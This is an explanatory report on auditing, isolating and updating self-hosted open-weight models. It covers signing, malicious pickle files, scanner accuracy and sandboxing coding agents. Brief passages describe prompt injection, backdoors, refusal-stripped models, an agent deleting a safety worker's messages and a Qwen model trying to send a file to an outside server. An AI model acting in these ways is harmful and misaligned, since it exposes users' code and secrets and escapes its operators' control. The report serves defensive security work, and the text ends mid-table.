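# Security auditing, isolation and updating of open-weight AI models run locally

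## What is in a downloaded model and what can go wrong

An open-weight model is an AI model whose developer publishes its weights, the billions of numbers adjusted during training, so that anyone can download the model and run it on their own machines. Examples include Alibaba's Qwen, Meta's Llama, Google's Gemma and the DeepSeek models. With a closed model such as Anthropic's Claude, the company keeps the weights private and customers send their requests to its servers. "Open source" is a stricter term than "open-weight". Rescorla (2026), in *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security*, reserves it for models whose entire training procedure is public, so that a third party could reproduce them. Most developers of open-weight models keep their training data private.

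Organisations run models themselves chiefly to save money and to keep their data in-house. A provider that receives confidential text can misuse it, lose it in a breach or have to hand it over. Rescorla cites a court order that required OpenAI to disclose over 20 million chat logs in its litigation with the New York Times. A self-hosted model runs on hardware the user controls, so no provider receives the text. But providers of hosted models do a good deal of security work that their customers never see, and an organisation that self-hosts has to do this work itself. It has to audit what it downloaded, isolate the running model to limit the damage from a fault, and update the system as people find flaws in it.

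Suppose a software company keeps its source code in private repositories and wants a coding agent, which is a model connected to tools that let it edit files, run commands or send requests. The company's contracts forbid it to send customers' code to outsiders, so it downloads an open-weight model from Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing models, and installs it on two of its own servers. The company has one security engineer.

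### How widely organisations use open-weight models

Nobody has a good count of the organisations in this position, so downloads are the usual substitute. Hugging Face (2026) reported 13 million users and more than 2 million public models on its site, and over 30% of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue, have verified accounts there. Chinese models made up 41% of downloads in the year to March 2026, more than any other country's. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) tracks only about 1,500 mainstream language models and finds a larger Chinese share, with 1.15 billion of 2.04 billion cumulative downloads by March 2026, or 56%, against 723 million for American models. Qwen alone accounts for 942 million. Developers also build on Chinese models. Of the models that South Korean accounts published on Hugging Face between January and August 2026, 49.3% were built on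 a Chinese model, according to a Korean think tank's study described in Global Times' *Chinese AI models underpin nearly half of S.Korean developers' new releases*.

The most quoted download figure is also the least reliable. In August 2026, Alibaba said Qwen had been downloaded more than 3 billion times in six months. *Alibaba AI models hit 3 billion downloads, passing Meta, Google* (Rai, 2026) reported this alongside Hugging Face's 2026 figures of 418 million for Google and 227 million for Meta. Alibaba's figure would average more than 500 million downloads a month, but Lambert and Brand counted 154 million in February. Global Times later gave the 3 billion as a cumulative total, which is more plausible but still well above the trend in Lambert and Brand's data.

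Downloads are a loose measure of use. Lambert and Brand's data count every request for a model file as a download, so an automated test system that fetches the same small model every night raises the count, while a bank that downloads a model once and serves it to all its staff adds almost nothing. Interviews suggest less use than the download counts do. Kulp (2026), in *Companies kick the tires on open-weight models amid AI cost crunches*, found in August that open-weight models were still far from the norm in large companies, though more popular in highly regulated industries, and that several executives were trying them out.

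### The parts of a model package

A model package is everything that arrives with a download, and the weights are by far the largest part of it. Older weights files use pickle, Python's general-purpose format for saving objects. A pickle file can contain instructions that run as soon as the file is opened by the inference engine, the software that loads a model and answers requests with it. The safer replacement, safetensors, can hold only the weights and a single block of descriptive data, according to Unit 42, the research group of the security firm Palo Alto Networks. Hugging Face's *Loading models* explains that the company's own loading library uses the safetensors version whenever a package has one.

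Small configuration files record the shape of the network and the default settings for generating text. The tokenizer holds the list of tokens, the word fragments that the system splits text into before the model processes it. A program reads values from these files as data.

The chat template is harder to classify. A conversation is a list of messages, but a model takes in one continuous text with markers that show where each speaker begins. The chat template is a small script, written in a language called Jinja, that converts the list into that text. It may be a separate file or part of the weights file, as it can be in GGUF, a format that packs a whole model into one file for quick loading. Whether a hostile template can run commands depends on the program that processes it. JFrog, a software security company, traced a 2024 flaw to versions of the llama-cpp-python library before 0.2.72,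 in which loading a malicious GGUF file could execute Python code. The same file did not execute code in the engine Ollama. In 2026 a similar flaw came to light in the engine SGLang, which, according to the security blog infosecge, processed templates without the restricted mode that Jinja provides for untrusted scripts. An auditor therefore has to consider the template together with the exact engine version that will process it. Even a template that cannot run commands can slip extra instructions into every conversation.

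Some packages openly include program code. A developer with an unusual model design may ship Python scripts with the weights. Hugging Face's *custom_generate_example*, for instance, has a folder of custom code alongside its configuration, tokenizer and template files. To use such scripts, the operator turns on the `trust_remote_code` option, which makes the loading library download and run Python from the package. Many engines don't need this option. According to *Hugging Face Model Repositories* (jifengwu2k, 2026), most of them support a fixed list of known designs, such as Llama and Qwen, and have their own loader for each. They take only data files from Hugging Face.

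Other people's modifications add more files. An adapter is a small file of weight changes that an engine applies on top of a base model, for instance to specialise it in one programming language. Quantisation stores the weights at lower numerical precision so that the model fits into less memory, and it produces a new file. A file's hash is a short fingerprint computed from its contents, and it changes if even one byte does. A quantised copy's hash therefore never matches that of the developer's original, even if nobody has tampered with the copy.

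This matters because many downloads come from intermediaries. Independent developers, many of whom quantise and redistribute other people's models, account for 39% of downloads on Hugging Face. Unsloth, a community account that publishes quantised builds, is the third-largest source of derivative models after Qwen and Google, according to the site's August 2026 report, as quoted by Constellation Research. The software company is a typical user. The full-size model does not fit on its two servers, so it downloads a quantised copy from a community account.

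### The software around the model

Weights do nothing until a program called an engine loads them. vLLM and SGLang are common choices for servers, and llama.cpp and Ollama for laptops and small machines. Like other programs, engines have bugs, which may go unfixed for a while. According to *Breaking Local AI Runtimes* by the security firm Cyera, five of ten vulnerabilities the firm found in llama.cpp had no official fix on 1 June 2026.

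The engine should run behind a gateway, a program that checks who is making each request and forwards only permitted ones. According to vLLM's *Security* guide, an operator can require a secret key in the engine itself, but the key protects only some of the addresses at which the server answers. Anyone who can reach the server can still use the model through another address without the key, pause it, or call the function that replaces its weights.

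The engine usually runs in a container, which gives a program its own files and a restricted view of the machine but shares the core of the host's operating system. The engine uses the graphics processors, which do the arithmetic, through system software called the GPU driver. The driver has high privileges and serves every container on the machine, so a flaw in it can undo the separation between them.

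All of these layers are executable code, and the files they leave behind can be executable too. vLLM keeps caches on disk to start faster and loads them without checking their integrity. Some of the cache formats can run code, so anyone who can write to the cache folder can potentially take over the engine, even if the model package was clean.

### Why an agent differs from a chat model

A model only produces text. A program around the model, which Rescorla calls the agent wrapper, turns that text into action. The wrapper sends the model the user's request with a list of available tools and a description of each. If the model outputs a specially structured request for one of them, the wrapper runs the tool and feeds the result back to the model, without notifying the user. This repeats until the model outputs an ordinary answer. A tool may look up a calendar, or it may run any command on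 the computer with all the rights of the person who started the agent.

When a chat model produces something wrong or malicious, a person still has to act on it before it does damage. This protection is imperfect, since a developer may paste faulty code without much thought. In an agent, the same error goes straight to a tool. Rescorla mentions an agent that began deleting the messages of a Meta employee working on AI safety. An agent's inputs are also riskier. It reads web pages, emails and other people's code, where an attacker can plant text that the model then follows as if it were an instruction from the user. This is known as prompt injection.

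The software company's agent can read every private repository, change files, run tests and install packages, and it holds the passwords that these jobs require. One bad command could delete work or send source code to a stranger, whereas a bad answer from a model that can only chat would just waste some of a developer's time. The remedy is to run the agent in a sandbox, an environment that limits which files, devices and networks a program can reach. The sandbox should especially limit egress, the network traffic that leaves it. This matters even when there is no attacker. In a test by the AI company Cohere, reported by CNA, a Qwen model tried to send a file to a server in Beijing. Operators cannot assume that these limits are on by default. For example, vLLM's demonstration tool for running model-written code uses a container, but the container has no network isolation unless the operator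 adds it, so the code may be able to reach the company's internal systems.

### What the provider no longer does

The provider of a hosted model filters requests and answers, watches for misuse and can close accounts. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* reports that Anthropic, for example, banned accounts that misused Claude and used the findings to strengthen its safeguards. When the software company runs its own model, nobody outside will notice if an employee or an intruder misuses it, so the company has to keep its own logs and set its own filters. The download includes the refusals that the developer trained into the weights, but anyone can remove them from a copy. Searching Hugging Face for "abliterated", the usual term for a model whose refusals have been removed, returns more than 8,000 models.

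llama.cpp's *Security Policy* asks users to run untrusted models in a sandbox, to check the hashes of downloads when they cannot isolate the model, and to keep the software patched. It says the project will not treat problems in these areas as its own vulnerabilities. The project's volunteer maintainers ask for at least 90 days to fix a flaw before anyone publishes it. Microsoft and NVIDIA also warn that responsibility for security shifts towards users, in joint guidance summarised in Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises*.

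The user also becomes responsible for updates, and gains control over when they happen. A hosted provider can change the model at any time, but the software company can pin its own deployment, fixing each file and program to an exact version by hash or by commit (the identifier of a saved state in a repository). A pinned system stays as the engineer reviewed it, including any flaws it had then. She learns of newly found flaws from the CVE list, a public catalogue that gives each known software vulnerability an identifier. A new version may fix those flaws but make the agent worse at some of its work. A case that the old version handled correctly and the new one gets wrong is called a negative flip.

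### Four faults and four audit questions

The possible failures sort into four kinds, and each leads to a different question.

| Fault | How it could reach the software company | Audit question |
|---|---|---|
| A substituted file | Someone uploads an altered copy under a familiar name and the engineer downloads it | Is this the published file? |
| Code that runs on loading | A pickle file or a script in the package starts a program with the engine's privileges | Does loading it run code? |
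| A flaw in the serving software | An intruder on the office network sends the engine a request that crashes it or takes it over | Is the software around it vulnerable? |
| Unwanted behaviour learned in the weights | The agent writes insecure code or sends out passwords because of how someone trained the model | Does the model behave acceptably? |

A good answer to one of these questions is little evidence of a good answer to the others. The first question is about provenance, the evidence of who published a file and what they made it from. If the file's hash matches the one the developer published, the company has the right file, but a developer can publish a bad model under its own name.

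The second and third are harder to keep apart than the table suggests. The security policy of PyTorch, the machine-learning library on which vLLM relies, equates running an untrusted model with running untrusted code. The obvious precaution is to refuse scripts from the package. But NVD's *CVE-2026-27893 Detail* (2026), an entry in the American government's vulnerability database, records that vLLM ignored that refusal for two model designs from version 0.10.1 until the fix in 0.18.0. An engineer who had explicitly switched remote code off could still have run untrusted code from a package. Whether loading a package runs code therefore depends partly on the engine and can change from one version to the next.

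The fourth question differs from the others because there may be no foreign code to find. The behaviour is spread through billions of numbers, in a file that is authentic, safe to load and served by fully patched software. Some bad behaviour will be plain unreliability, which ordinary testing can reveal. The worst case is a backdoor, hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger, so tests that don't include the trigger will miss it. Comparing the model with a reference checkpoint, a trusted copy of the original weights, can reveal tampering after release, but not a backdoor that the original developer put there. The llama.cpp policy states that no reliable method exists for detecting malicious models, and recommends a sandbox instead.

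## Checking where a model file came from

The software company's engineer has downloaded a quantised copy of a Qwen model from a community account. Before testing it, she needs to know whether it is the file she meant to download. She can check a hash, a digital signature or a transparency log entry, each of which proves something different.

### Hashes, signatures and logs

To check a hash, the engineer computes her file's hash and compares it with one she trusts. With a modern hash function such as SHA-256, nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same hash, so a match means that her file is identical to the one that produced the trusted hash.

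The difficulty is getting a trustworthy hash. An intruder who takes over the account that hosts a model can swap the weights and change the hash on the download page to match. A hash from that page therefore shows that the file arrived undamaged, but very little else. A hash from a separate source, such as the developer's own website or the engineer's notes from an earlier review of the same file, is much stronger evidence because an attacker would have to tamper with both places.

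With digital signatures, the engineer doesn't need a new trusted hash for every release. The developer has a private key, which it keeps secret, and a matching public key, which it gives to everyone. It computes the file's hash and uses the private key to turn the hash into a signature. Anyone with the public key can check that the signature fits the file, but only someone with the private key could have made it. The engineer has to obtain the genuine public key only once to verify every later release. If she copies the key from the page that hosts the file, an attacker who can replace the file there may be able to replace the key too. A signature also gives no protection if someone steals the private key, because the thief can make valid signatures.

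A transparency log, a public list of signing events that nobody can quietly edit afterwards, makes such misuse easier to notice. Sigstore, an open-source project for signing software, runs one named Rekor. It also offers "keyless" signing, in which the developer has no long-term private key to lose. The developer logs in with an existing account, such as a Google or GitHub account, and Sigstore issues a certificate that ties a temporary key to that account for a few minutes. The developer signs the file and discards the key, and Rekor keeps a record proving that the signing took place while the certificate was valid. An attacker who takes over the account can still sign a bad model but leaves a public trace, which helps only if the developer watches the log. Publishers can instead use an ordinary long-lived key. Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* explains that the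 user then checks the signature against the public key of a signer she already trusts.

### Signing a whole model package

An attacker can tamper with a model package by changing a single file, such as the chat template, while leaving the weights and their hash untouched. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body, therefore developed a way to sign the package as a unit. *Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, 2025) announced the software's release in April, and *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) set out the format in June. The program computes the hash of every file, lists the hashes in a manifest, and signs the manifest. The signature is a separate file, so publishers don't have to repackage anything. If someone alters the template, its hash no longer matches the manifest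 and the check fails.

The engineer has to know whose signature to expect, because anyone can sign a package with their own account, and a valid signature shows only that somebody signed it. The commands in Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* have the user enter the signer's claimed identity and the login service that confirms it. The engineer needs to find out from the developer, not from the download page, which identity it uses to sign releases.

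Maruseac and colleagues want developers to sign models during training and users to check the signatures whenever a model is uploaded to a hub, chosen for an application, or used to build another model. They point out that hubs such as Hugging Face and Kaggle did not show whether an upload matched what its developer had trained.

Adoption of the signing standard looks patchy. According to NVIDIA's *Model Signature Verification*, the company signs every model in its NGC Catalog. HiddenLayer, a security firm, also names NGC as its example of a hub adopting the standard. Staff of both companies helped write the standard, so this is weak evidence that it has spread. There seems to be no public count of signed models on Hugging Face, where the software company got its copy. If a package is unsigned, the engineer has to compare its hashes with ones from a separate source.

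Even a signed package may reveal little about what went into it. A bill of materials is meant to provide that information. *Models don't have passports* (Chang, Shah and colleagues, 2026), a study by Cisco and the company VAIL, lists what one could include for a model: the base checkpoints and how the developer modified or merged them, the main datasets, any models that generated training data or scored answers, the licences, and anyone who can still access or update the model after deployment. If a flaw turns up in a base model, a company can use these records to check quickly whether any model it runs is derived from that one. But most entries are the developer's own account of its work, and they may be incomplete or wrong even when a signature proves who wrote them.

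### The Microsoft and NVIDIA guidance

On 16 October 2026, Scovetta (2026) announced Microsoft and NVIDIA's joint guidance in *Managing open-weight model risk in enterprise deployments*. The paper sorts the risks of open-weight models into five categories and 30 narrower types. According to Help Net Security, its advice on audits is to "establish provenance before behavior". The paper's reason is that "No volume of behavioral testing establishes what an artifact is, only how it behaves".

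The order makes sense because test results apply only to the file that was tested. If an outside laboratory has tested the original Qwen release and found that it refuses dangerous requests, the software company can't rely on that result, because it doesn't run that release. The paper warns that fine-tuning (further training), merging or compressing a model can weaken its safeguards without affecting its performance on ordinary tasks, so a copy that works well may still have lost them.

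If a model has no signature, the paper tells organisations to record its integrity as an open risk. This is a sensible compromise, because banning unsigned models would presumably rule out much of what people download. The software company could note that it can't confirm who made its copy, and so give the agent fewer permissions.

The paper also recommends controls that an organisation can change quickly, such as filters on inputs and outputs, access restrictions, rate limits and human oversight, because developers may take a long time to retrain and redistribute weights after a new threat appears. The engineer could keep the same weights for months and still block a new kind of malicious request on the day she hears of it. She has to follow more than vulnerability reports to learn of such threats, and the paper suggests watching for new variants of the model, new ways of misusing it and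 changes to the repository that distributes it.

Both companies have money at stake. NVIDIA sells the chips on which most people run these models, and NDTV's *Exclusive-US DOJ is inquiring about Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face, sources say* reports that the company has agreed to buy Hugging Face for $12.93 billion. The deal should close in the first half of 2027. US Justice Department officials have asked whether it would let NVIDIA capture a fundamental distribution point for AI. Microsoft sells security software and offers open-weight models through its cloud. Both companies signed an open letter in favour of such models in July 2026, according to SiliconANGLE. They therefore have reason to present the risks as manageable and to make customers responsible for handling them. A rule that marks unsigned models as a risk also favours NVIDIA's catalogue, which is already signed. The case for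 checking provenance first is still sound, but the paper only gives advice and includes no measurement of how much its controls reduce harm.

The companies' next release dealt mostly with model behaviour. On 1 December, NVIDIA launched Model Risk Bench, a set of tools it developed with Microsoft and others. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA and Microsoft Develop New AI Risk Controls for Open Models*, the tools combine the paper's list of risks with tests and further training to correct the problems the tests find.

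### Names that change hands

Models on Hugging Face are identified by an account name and a model name, and many programs fetch them by these names alone. Unit 42 showed in 2025 that this is unsafe, because when an organisation deletes its account, anyone can register the account name again and upload a different model under the old model name. Programs that request the original then receive the replacement.

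If the owner deleted the account, downloads fail until somebody else registers the name, which may give users some warning. But if the owner transferred its models to another account before deleting the old one, as might happen after a company merger, Hugging Face redirects requests to the new address and downloads keep working. A stranger who then registers the old name overrides the redirect, and users see no interruption.

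Unit 42 tried taking over abandoned account names on two commercial platforms, Google's Vertex AI and Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry. Both catalogues listed models whose original accounts no longer existed, and Google's marked some of them as verified. The researchers registered an abandoned name for each platform and uploaded a model containing code that connected back to them. When they deployed the models, they gained access to the environments that ran them, though Google's was a container with limited reach. After Unit 42 reported the problem in February 2025, Google began scanning daily for models whose owners had disappeared. The researchers also found thousands of public code repositories that referred to names anyone could claim. These findings show that the method works and that many projects are exposed, but not how often criminals use it.

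### Pinning a download

Even an honest account owner can change a model without warning. Each model on Hugging Face is a Git repository, a folder that keeps the history of its changes. Requesting a model by name fetches the latest version on its main branch. A branch is a label that the owner can point at new files at any time. If the software company sets up its second server a week after the first, the two may run different models.

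The engineer pins the download by setting the command's `revision` option to a commit identifier. Git computes this identifier from the contents of the repository, including the SHA-256 hashes of large weights files. A stranger who takes over the account name therefore has no practical way to offer different files under the old identifier, and the download fails instead. Version tags such as "v1.0" are easier to read, but the owner can move them to a different commit.

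Even with a pinned commit, the engineer relies on Hugging Face to deliver the right files. She can verify them herself by recording each file's hash during her review and checking it on both servers. For sensitive systems, Unit 42 recommends copying the whole repository to internal storage after scanning it. Unit 42 also found model names in default settings, documentation and example notebooks, so a search for unpinned references has to cover those as well as the main program.

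### Quantised and merged copies

None of this shows that the software company's quantised copy came from Alibaba's original. Quantising changes the file, so its hash no longer matches, and a signature from Alibaba would cover only Alibaba's files. A signature from the community account would show who made the copy, but the engineer would still have to trust the account's claim about which model it started from. A merged model combines the weights of several others, so the same problem applies to each of them.

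Her cleanest option is to quantise the model herself. She would download the original at a pinned commit, check its hashes or signature, convert it with a pinned version of the quantisation program, and sign the result with the company's own key. Simple quantisation methods process the weights piece by piece, so they need much less hardware than running the full model. She could also try to reproduce the community copy. If the account has published its exact program version and settings, the conversion may give an identical file, and matching hashes would confirm that the community copy is an unaltered conversion of the original.

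### Recovering a model's ancestry from its weights

When the records are missing, the weights may contain some evidence of a model's origin. Chang and colleagues tested this on NVIDIA's Nemotron family, a convenient case because NVIDIA documents which models it built from Qwen weights, which from Meta's Llama and which from its own weights.

The study used two kinds of fingerprint. Cisco's tool compares the models' weights directly and combines five measurements into one similarity score. VAIL's tool runs each model on a fixed input and computes a summary of how the output depends on that input. For each Nemotron model, the researchers found the 15 nearest neighbours in a catalogue with Cisco's tool and the 100 nearest with VAIL's, then counted how many were Qwen models. If ancestry did not affect the fingerprints, Qwen's share of the neighbours should be about the same as its share of the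 whole catalogue.

| Nemotron models built from | Average Qwen share, Cisco (range) | Average Qwen share, VAIL (range) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen weights | 20.9% (7–33%) | 28.1% (0–54%) |
| NVIDIA's own weights | 11.9% (7–33%) | 20.4% (1–38%) |
| Llama weights | 0.0% (0–0%) | 3.9% (0–18%) |
| Share in the whole catalogue | 12.0% of 184 models | 14.9% of 1,159 models |

The Qwen-based models had 1.74 times as many Qwen neighbours as expected with Cisco's tool and 1.89 times as many with VAIL's. Google's models, which have no documented Qwen ancestry, had no more Qwen neighbours than expected with either tool. The order of the three groups is unlikely to be due to chance. When the researchers shuffled the models among the groups 100,000 times, an order at least this strong came up once in VAIL's data and never in Cisco's.

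VAIL's method also places models with NVIDIA's own weights closer to Qwen than expected from the catalogue, while Cisco's method doesn't. NVIDIA has used Qwen models to generate training data, which could make a model behave like Qwen without inheriting its weights. The study can't separate this effect from differences between the two catalogues.

These are averages over groups, but an auditor usually has one file. In Cisco's data, the shares for Qwen-based models and for NVIDIA's own-weight models both range from 7% to 33%, so a model with a 20% share could belong to either group. On average, about three of a Qwen-based model's 15 neighbours are Qwen models, where fewer than two would be normal. Many of the Nemotron models are close variants of one another, so they provide less independent evidence than the same number of unrelated models would. Both companies were testing their own methods,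 but they make modest claims, treating similarity as a reason to investigate and not as proof of descent. The study also didn't test whether a particular file comes from a particular parent, which is what the engineer would ask.

### What a valid signature leaves open

NVIDIA's signature on a Nemotron model identifies NVIDIA as the publisher. The signature is valid even if the model started out as Qwen weights, and any flaws that survived from Qwen are still in the signed model. Chang and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which deliberately planted backdoors survived further training, so a new publisher's training may not remove flaws in the original weights.

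A signature also doesn't guarantee that a file was safe when it was signed. An attacker can sign a package containing malicious code with their own key, and it will pass the check for that key. If an outsider slipped poisoned examples into the training data, even a careful developer could still sign the resulting model in good faith, and the hash, signature and log entry would all be valid.

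## Measurements of malicious model files and the scanners that look for them

Once the software company's engineer knows where her Qwen copy came from, she has to find out whether loading it runs code. That depends mainly on its file formats.

### How a pickle file runs code

Pickle saves a Python object, such as a table of weights or a whole neural network, as a list of instructions for rebuilding it. Python loads the file by carrying them out in order. Most are harmless steps like creating a list or adding a number to it. But Python can rebuild some objects only by calling a function, so pickle also has instructions that fetch a function from any library on the machine and call it with inputs stored in the file. *SafePickle* (Ohayon, Gilkarov and Dubin, 2026) counts 68 kinds of instruction, six of which can run code.

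An attacker can use these to call a function that starts another program. Python doesn't check whether the call has anything to do with a neural network. The program runs with the engine's privileges, and the user may see nothing unusual, because the real weights can still load normally.

Pickle is designed to work this way, so no patch will remove the danger. Its documentation warns against loading files from untrusted sources. But PyTorch built its file format on pickle, and many developers keep using pickle because it can save almost anything.

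### What safetensors removes and what it leaves

A safetensors file begins with a table that lists the name, shape, number type and position of each block of weights, and the weights follow as plain numbers. It contains no instructions to fetch or call anything, so the program that reads it only copies numbers into memory. GGUF is similar but can hold more descriptive data, including the tokenizer and the chat template. *DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) classes both as data-based formats, which are safer to load than code-based ones such as pickle.

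Unlike pickle, safetensors can't save a model's design, so an unusual design may still need the custom scripts that `trust_remote_code` allows. These scripts can do anything a malicious pickle file could. *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution in Machine Learning Model Hosting* (Siddiq, Romel and colleagues, 2026) analysed about 600 online discussions and code changes concerning this option and a similar one in PyTorch. Many users thought `trust_remote_code` only let the loader read a model's metadata, and some confused it with pinning a version.

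The chat template is a risk whatever format the weights are in. It can contain conditions, so an altered one could add an instruction only in certain conversations. The user wouldn't see the addition, because the engine applies the template after the user sends the message. Whoever makes a quantised GGUF copy can change the template. This is easy to check, because most templates are short enough to read and the engineer can compare hers with the one in Alibaba's original repository. Engines such as vLLM and llama.cpp also let her use Alibaba's template instead of the one in the download.

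Programs that read data-based formats can still have bugs. A GGUF file records how many entries it contains and the length of each. If the reader uses a false length without checking it, it may write past the end of its reserved memory, which an attacker can sometimes exploit to run code. In 2024, researchers at Databricks found several bugs of this kind in the GGUF reader of the library behind llama.cpp, and Ollama has also had a serious flaw in how it reads GGUF files. Unlike the danger in pickle, these are ordinary bugs that an engine update can fix.

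Some file formats that appear to hold only data can also cause code to run. Keras, a library for building neural networks, and Skops, a tool for saving simpler machine-learning models, both describe a model's structure in JSON, a text format. But the JSON names Python objects, which the loader looks up and builds. *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues, 2025) reports six flaws in Keras and Skops, each of which let a crafted model run the attacker's code. The maintainers fixed them, but Google's security team told the researchers that it no longer considered Keras's "safe mode" a security boundary, because "models are code".

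The name "safe mode" still reassured users. The researchers surveyed 53 people who had shared or loaded models, and their average comfort with loading someone else's Keras model rose from 4.5 out of 10 with safe mode off to 7.8 with it on.

### How common the risky files are

Pickle has become a minority format among popular new models, but it is still in use. Qin and colleagues examined 10,023 Hugging Face repositories that were created between July 2025 and June 2026 and had more than 1,000 downloads a month. They found 9,544 pickle-based files in 929 (9.3%) of them. Publishers of these 929 repositories included OpenAI, NVIDIA and IBM, and the most popular model among them had 7.2 million downloads a month.

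Pickle seems to be more common than safetensors across all uploads. Ohayon and colleagues report that users uploaded over 1.3 million pickle-based files to Hugging Face in two recent quarters, against about 900,000 safetensors files. Less popular models may be slower to change format. File counts may also exaggerate the difference, since the pickle repositories in Qin and colleagues' sample held about ten files each on average.

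Some of these files are useless to the person downloading the model. For instance, Hugging Face's transformers library automatically saves training settings in a pickle file called `training_args.bin`, which an engineer who only wants to run the model doesn't need to download.

Custom code is rarer. Siddiq and colleagues found it in 36,697 of 2,107,935 Hugging Face repositories (1.74%), and in about 45,000 repositories across five model-sharing sites. But 64% of the Hugging Face models with custom code were for generating text, so a company looking for a language model may find custom code in more than 1.74% of the repositories it considers.

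There is little evidence that attackers use this route. Siddiq and colleagues searched the scripts with 7,657 malware signatures, and most of the matches were to file formats or checks for virtual machines, with no clear sign of malware. Signatures only match known attacks, so this doesn't prove that the scripts are safe. But the scripts are ordinary text, and about 67,000 of the files could run during loading, fewer than two per repository on average. An engineer at a company that uses a few models could realistically read them by hand.

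### How many models are malicious

To count malicious models, researchers have to examine what each model's code does, because harmless models also call functions that look suspicious. The largest recent count is in Ali and Case (2026), *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do*. Their program, ModelShield, loads and runs each model and records its effects on the machine. They scanned 145,000 models uploaded between 25 March and 5 May 2026, of which 105,000 were on Hugging Face, 30,000 on the Chinese site ModelScope and 10,000 on Kaggle. They found 41 malicious models, all on Hugging Face.

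*Lifecycle-Aware Dynamic Analysis for Secure ML Model Execution* (Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues, 2026) used a similar method on files from repositories last updated in 2025. An older study, MalHug by Zhao and colleagues, analysed suspicious code without running it.

| Study | What it checked | Malicious | Approximate rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| MalHug | Over 705,000 Hugging Face models | 91 | 1 in 7,700 |
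| Digregorio and colleagues, 2026 | 77,974 Hugging Face model files | 23 | 1 in 3,400 |
| Ali and Case, main study | 145,000 models on three sites | 41 | 1 in 3,500 |
| Ali and Case, continued to August 2026 | 224,164 Hugging Face models | 105 | 1 in 2,100 |

The studies used different methods and samples, so their rates don't show a trend. The rates are also likely to be too low. Digregorio and colleagues only loaded the files, which could miss models that do their damage later, when they run, as 19 of Ali and Case's 41 did. Ali and Case also ran four other scanners on 10,000 of the models and inspected every file that any of them flagged. ModelShield had missed three of the eight files they confirmed as malicious.

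Many models labelled "malicious" are harmless experiments. Ali and Case describe only two of their 41 models as real-world malware. One was presented as a Qwen2 model that needed about 300 MB of weights, but its weights file was only 10.2 kB. Loading it opened a reverse shell, a connection through which an attacker can type commands on the victim's machine. The model was on Hugging Face for three days and was downloaded 108 times, and none of the site's scanners flagged it. Hugging Face removed it within two days of the researchers' report. Comparing the file's size with that of the supposed model would have shown that something was wrong.

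The other imitated an adapter. When loaded, it collected details of the machine, its user accounts and its environment variables, which often hold passwords and access keys, and sent them to outside servers. An engineer who vets a base model carefully but then adds a small adapter from a stranger could still load it.

Ali and Case kept scanning until August and found two more pieces of malware. One was disguised as a version of the language model MiniLM and had 126 downloads when they detected it, less than an hour after upload. Most of the downloads were probably automated, since it is unlikely that so many people had found an unknown model by then.

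The best-known earlier case is nullifAI, which the security firm ReversingLabs made public in February 2025. Its researchers found two models on Hugging Face that opened reverse shells, and PickleScan, the site's scanner for pickle files, had not flagged either. Hugging Face took them down within a day of the report. ReversingLabs thought the models looked more like a test of a method than an attack on real targets.

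### How far flagged models spread

A dangerous model can reach people who never chose to download it, because other software may fetch it for them. Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026), in *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain*, took 16,977 Hugging Face models that the security company Protect AI had flagged and looked for them elsewhere. On GitHub, the main site for sharing source code, 5,040 projects mentioned at least one of the models. Together, these projects mentioned 3,757 of the models (22.1%) a total of 21,313 times. Of these projects, 111 also published a total of 185 ready-made software packages, most of them container images. Developers had fine-tuned 136 of the flagged models into 419 new ones, and 1,239 web apps on Hugging Face used a flagged model.

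One small sentiment classifier appeared in 449 GitHub projects and 82 web apps. It had 24 fine-tuned descendants, only four of which had moved to safetensors.

Nguyen and colleagues call these models vulnerable, but a scanner's flag is weak evidence of that. The model the projects mentioned most often was one of Hugging Face's own test models. A mention in source code also doesn't prove that anyone loads the file. The study is therefore better evidence of how widely a malicious model could spread than of how widely any has spread. It also suggests that little would stop one from spreading, because none of the recurring code patterns the researchers extracted from 1,156 Python files that used flagged models included a check of where the model came from.

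### Four kinds of defence

The oldest scanners use blocklists of dangerous functions. PickleScan and ModelScan read a pickle file's instructions without running them and look for functions on their blocklists. PickleScan also has a list of harmless functions and marks functions on neither list for caution. A blocklist will always have gaps because Python and its libraries contain so many functions. A scanner may also fail to find or read all of the instructions. In 2025 the security firm Sonatype reported four vulnerabilities in PickleScan and JFrog reported three more, each of which could let a malicious file pass. An organisation that runs its own copy of PickleScan has to keep it updated and should rescan files that an old version cleared.

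Fickling, by contrast, has an allowlist of functions known to be harmless and flags everything else. An attacker can't get past it just by using a dangerous function that isn't listed, but it also flags harmless models that use unlisted functions.

While loading a file, restricted loaders refuse to call any function that isn't on an allowlist. The file either loads or doesn't, so the user has no warning to interpret. PyTorch's weights-only mode, now the default, accepts little more than weights and simple values such as numbers and text. But its users still have to get the code for the model's design separately, and that code may be as untrustworthy as the file. PickleBall creates a separate allowlist for each machine-learning library by analysing the library's source code to see which functions its models need.

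The last approach is to run the file and watch what it does. ModelShield records system calls, the requests a program makes to the operating system to open a file, start another program or use the network. A framework like PyTorch makes thousands of these on its own, so ModelShield identifies the ones the model caused and compares them with 195 patterns of malicious behaviour. One pattern is reading a file of login keys and then sending a similar amount of data to an outside address. RE-MOAT, Digregorio and colleagues' program, instead uses a short list of the actions a normal model needs at each stage of use and flags anything else.

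Both teams tested their programs and several others on nearly the same set of about 250 harmless and 80 malicious pickle files, which PickleBall's developers had collected.

| Defence | Method | Harmless files flagged or refused | Malicious files missed | Tested by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PickleScan | Blocklist | 16 of 252 (6%) | 5 of 84 (6%) | Ali and Case |
| ModelScan | Blocklist | 16 of 252 (6%) | 9 of 84 (11%) | Ali and Case |
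| Fickling | Allowlist | 252 of 252 (100%) | 82 of 84 (98%) | Ali and Case |
| Fickling | Allowlist | 96 of 254 (38%) | 0 of 80 (0%) | Digregorio and colleagues, 2026 |
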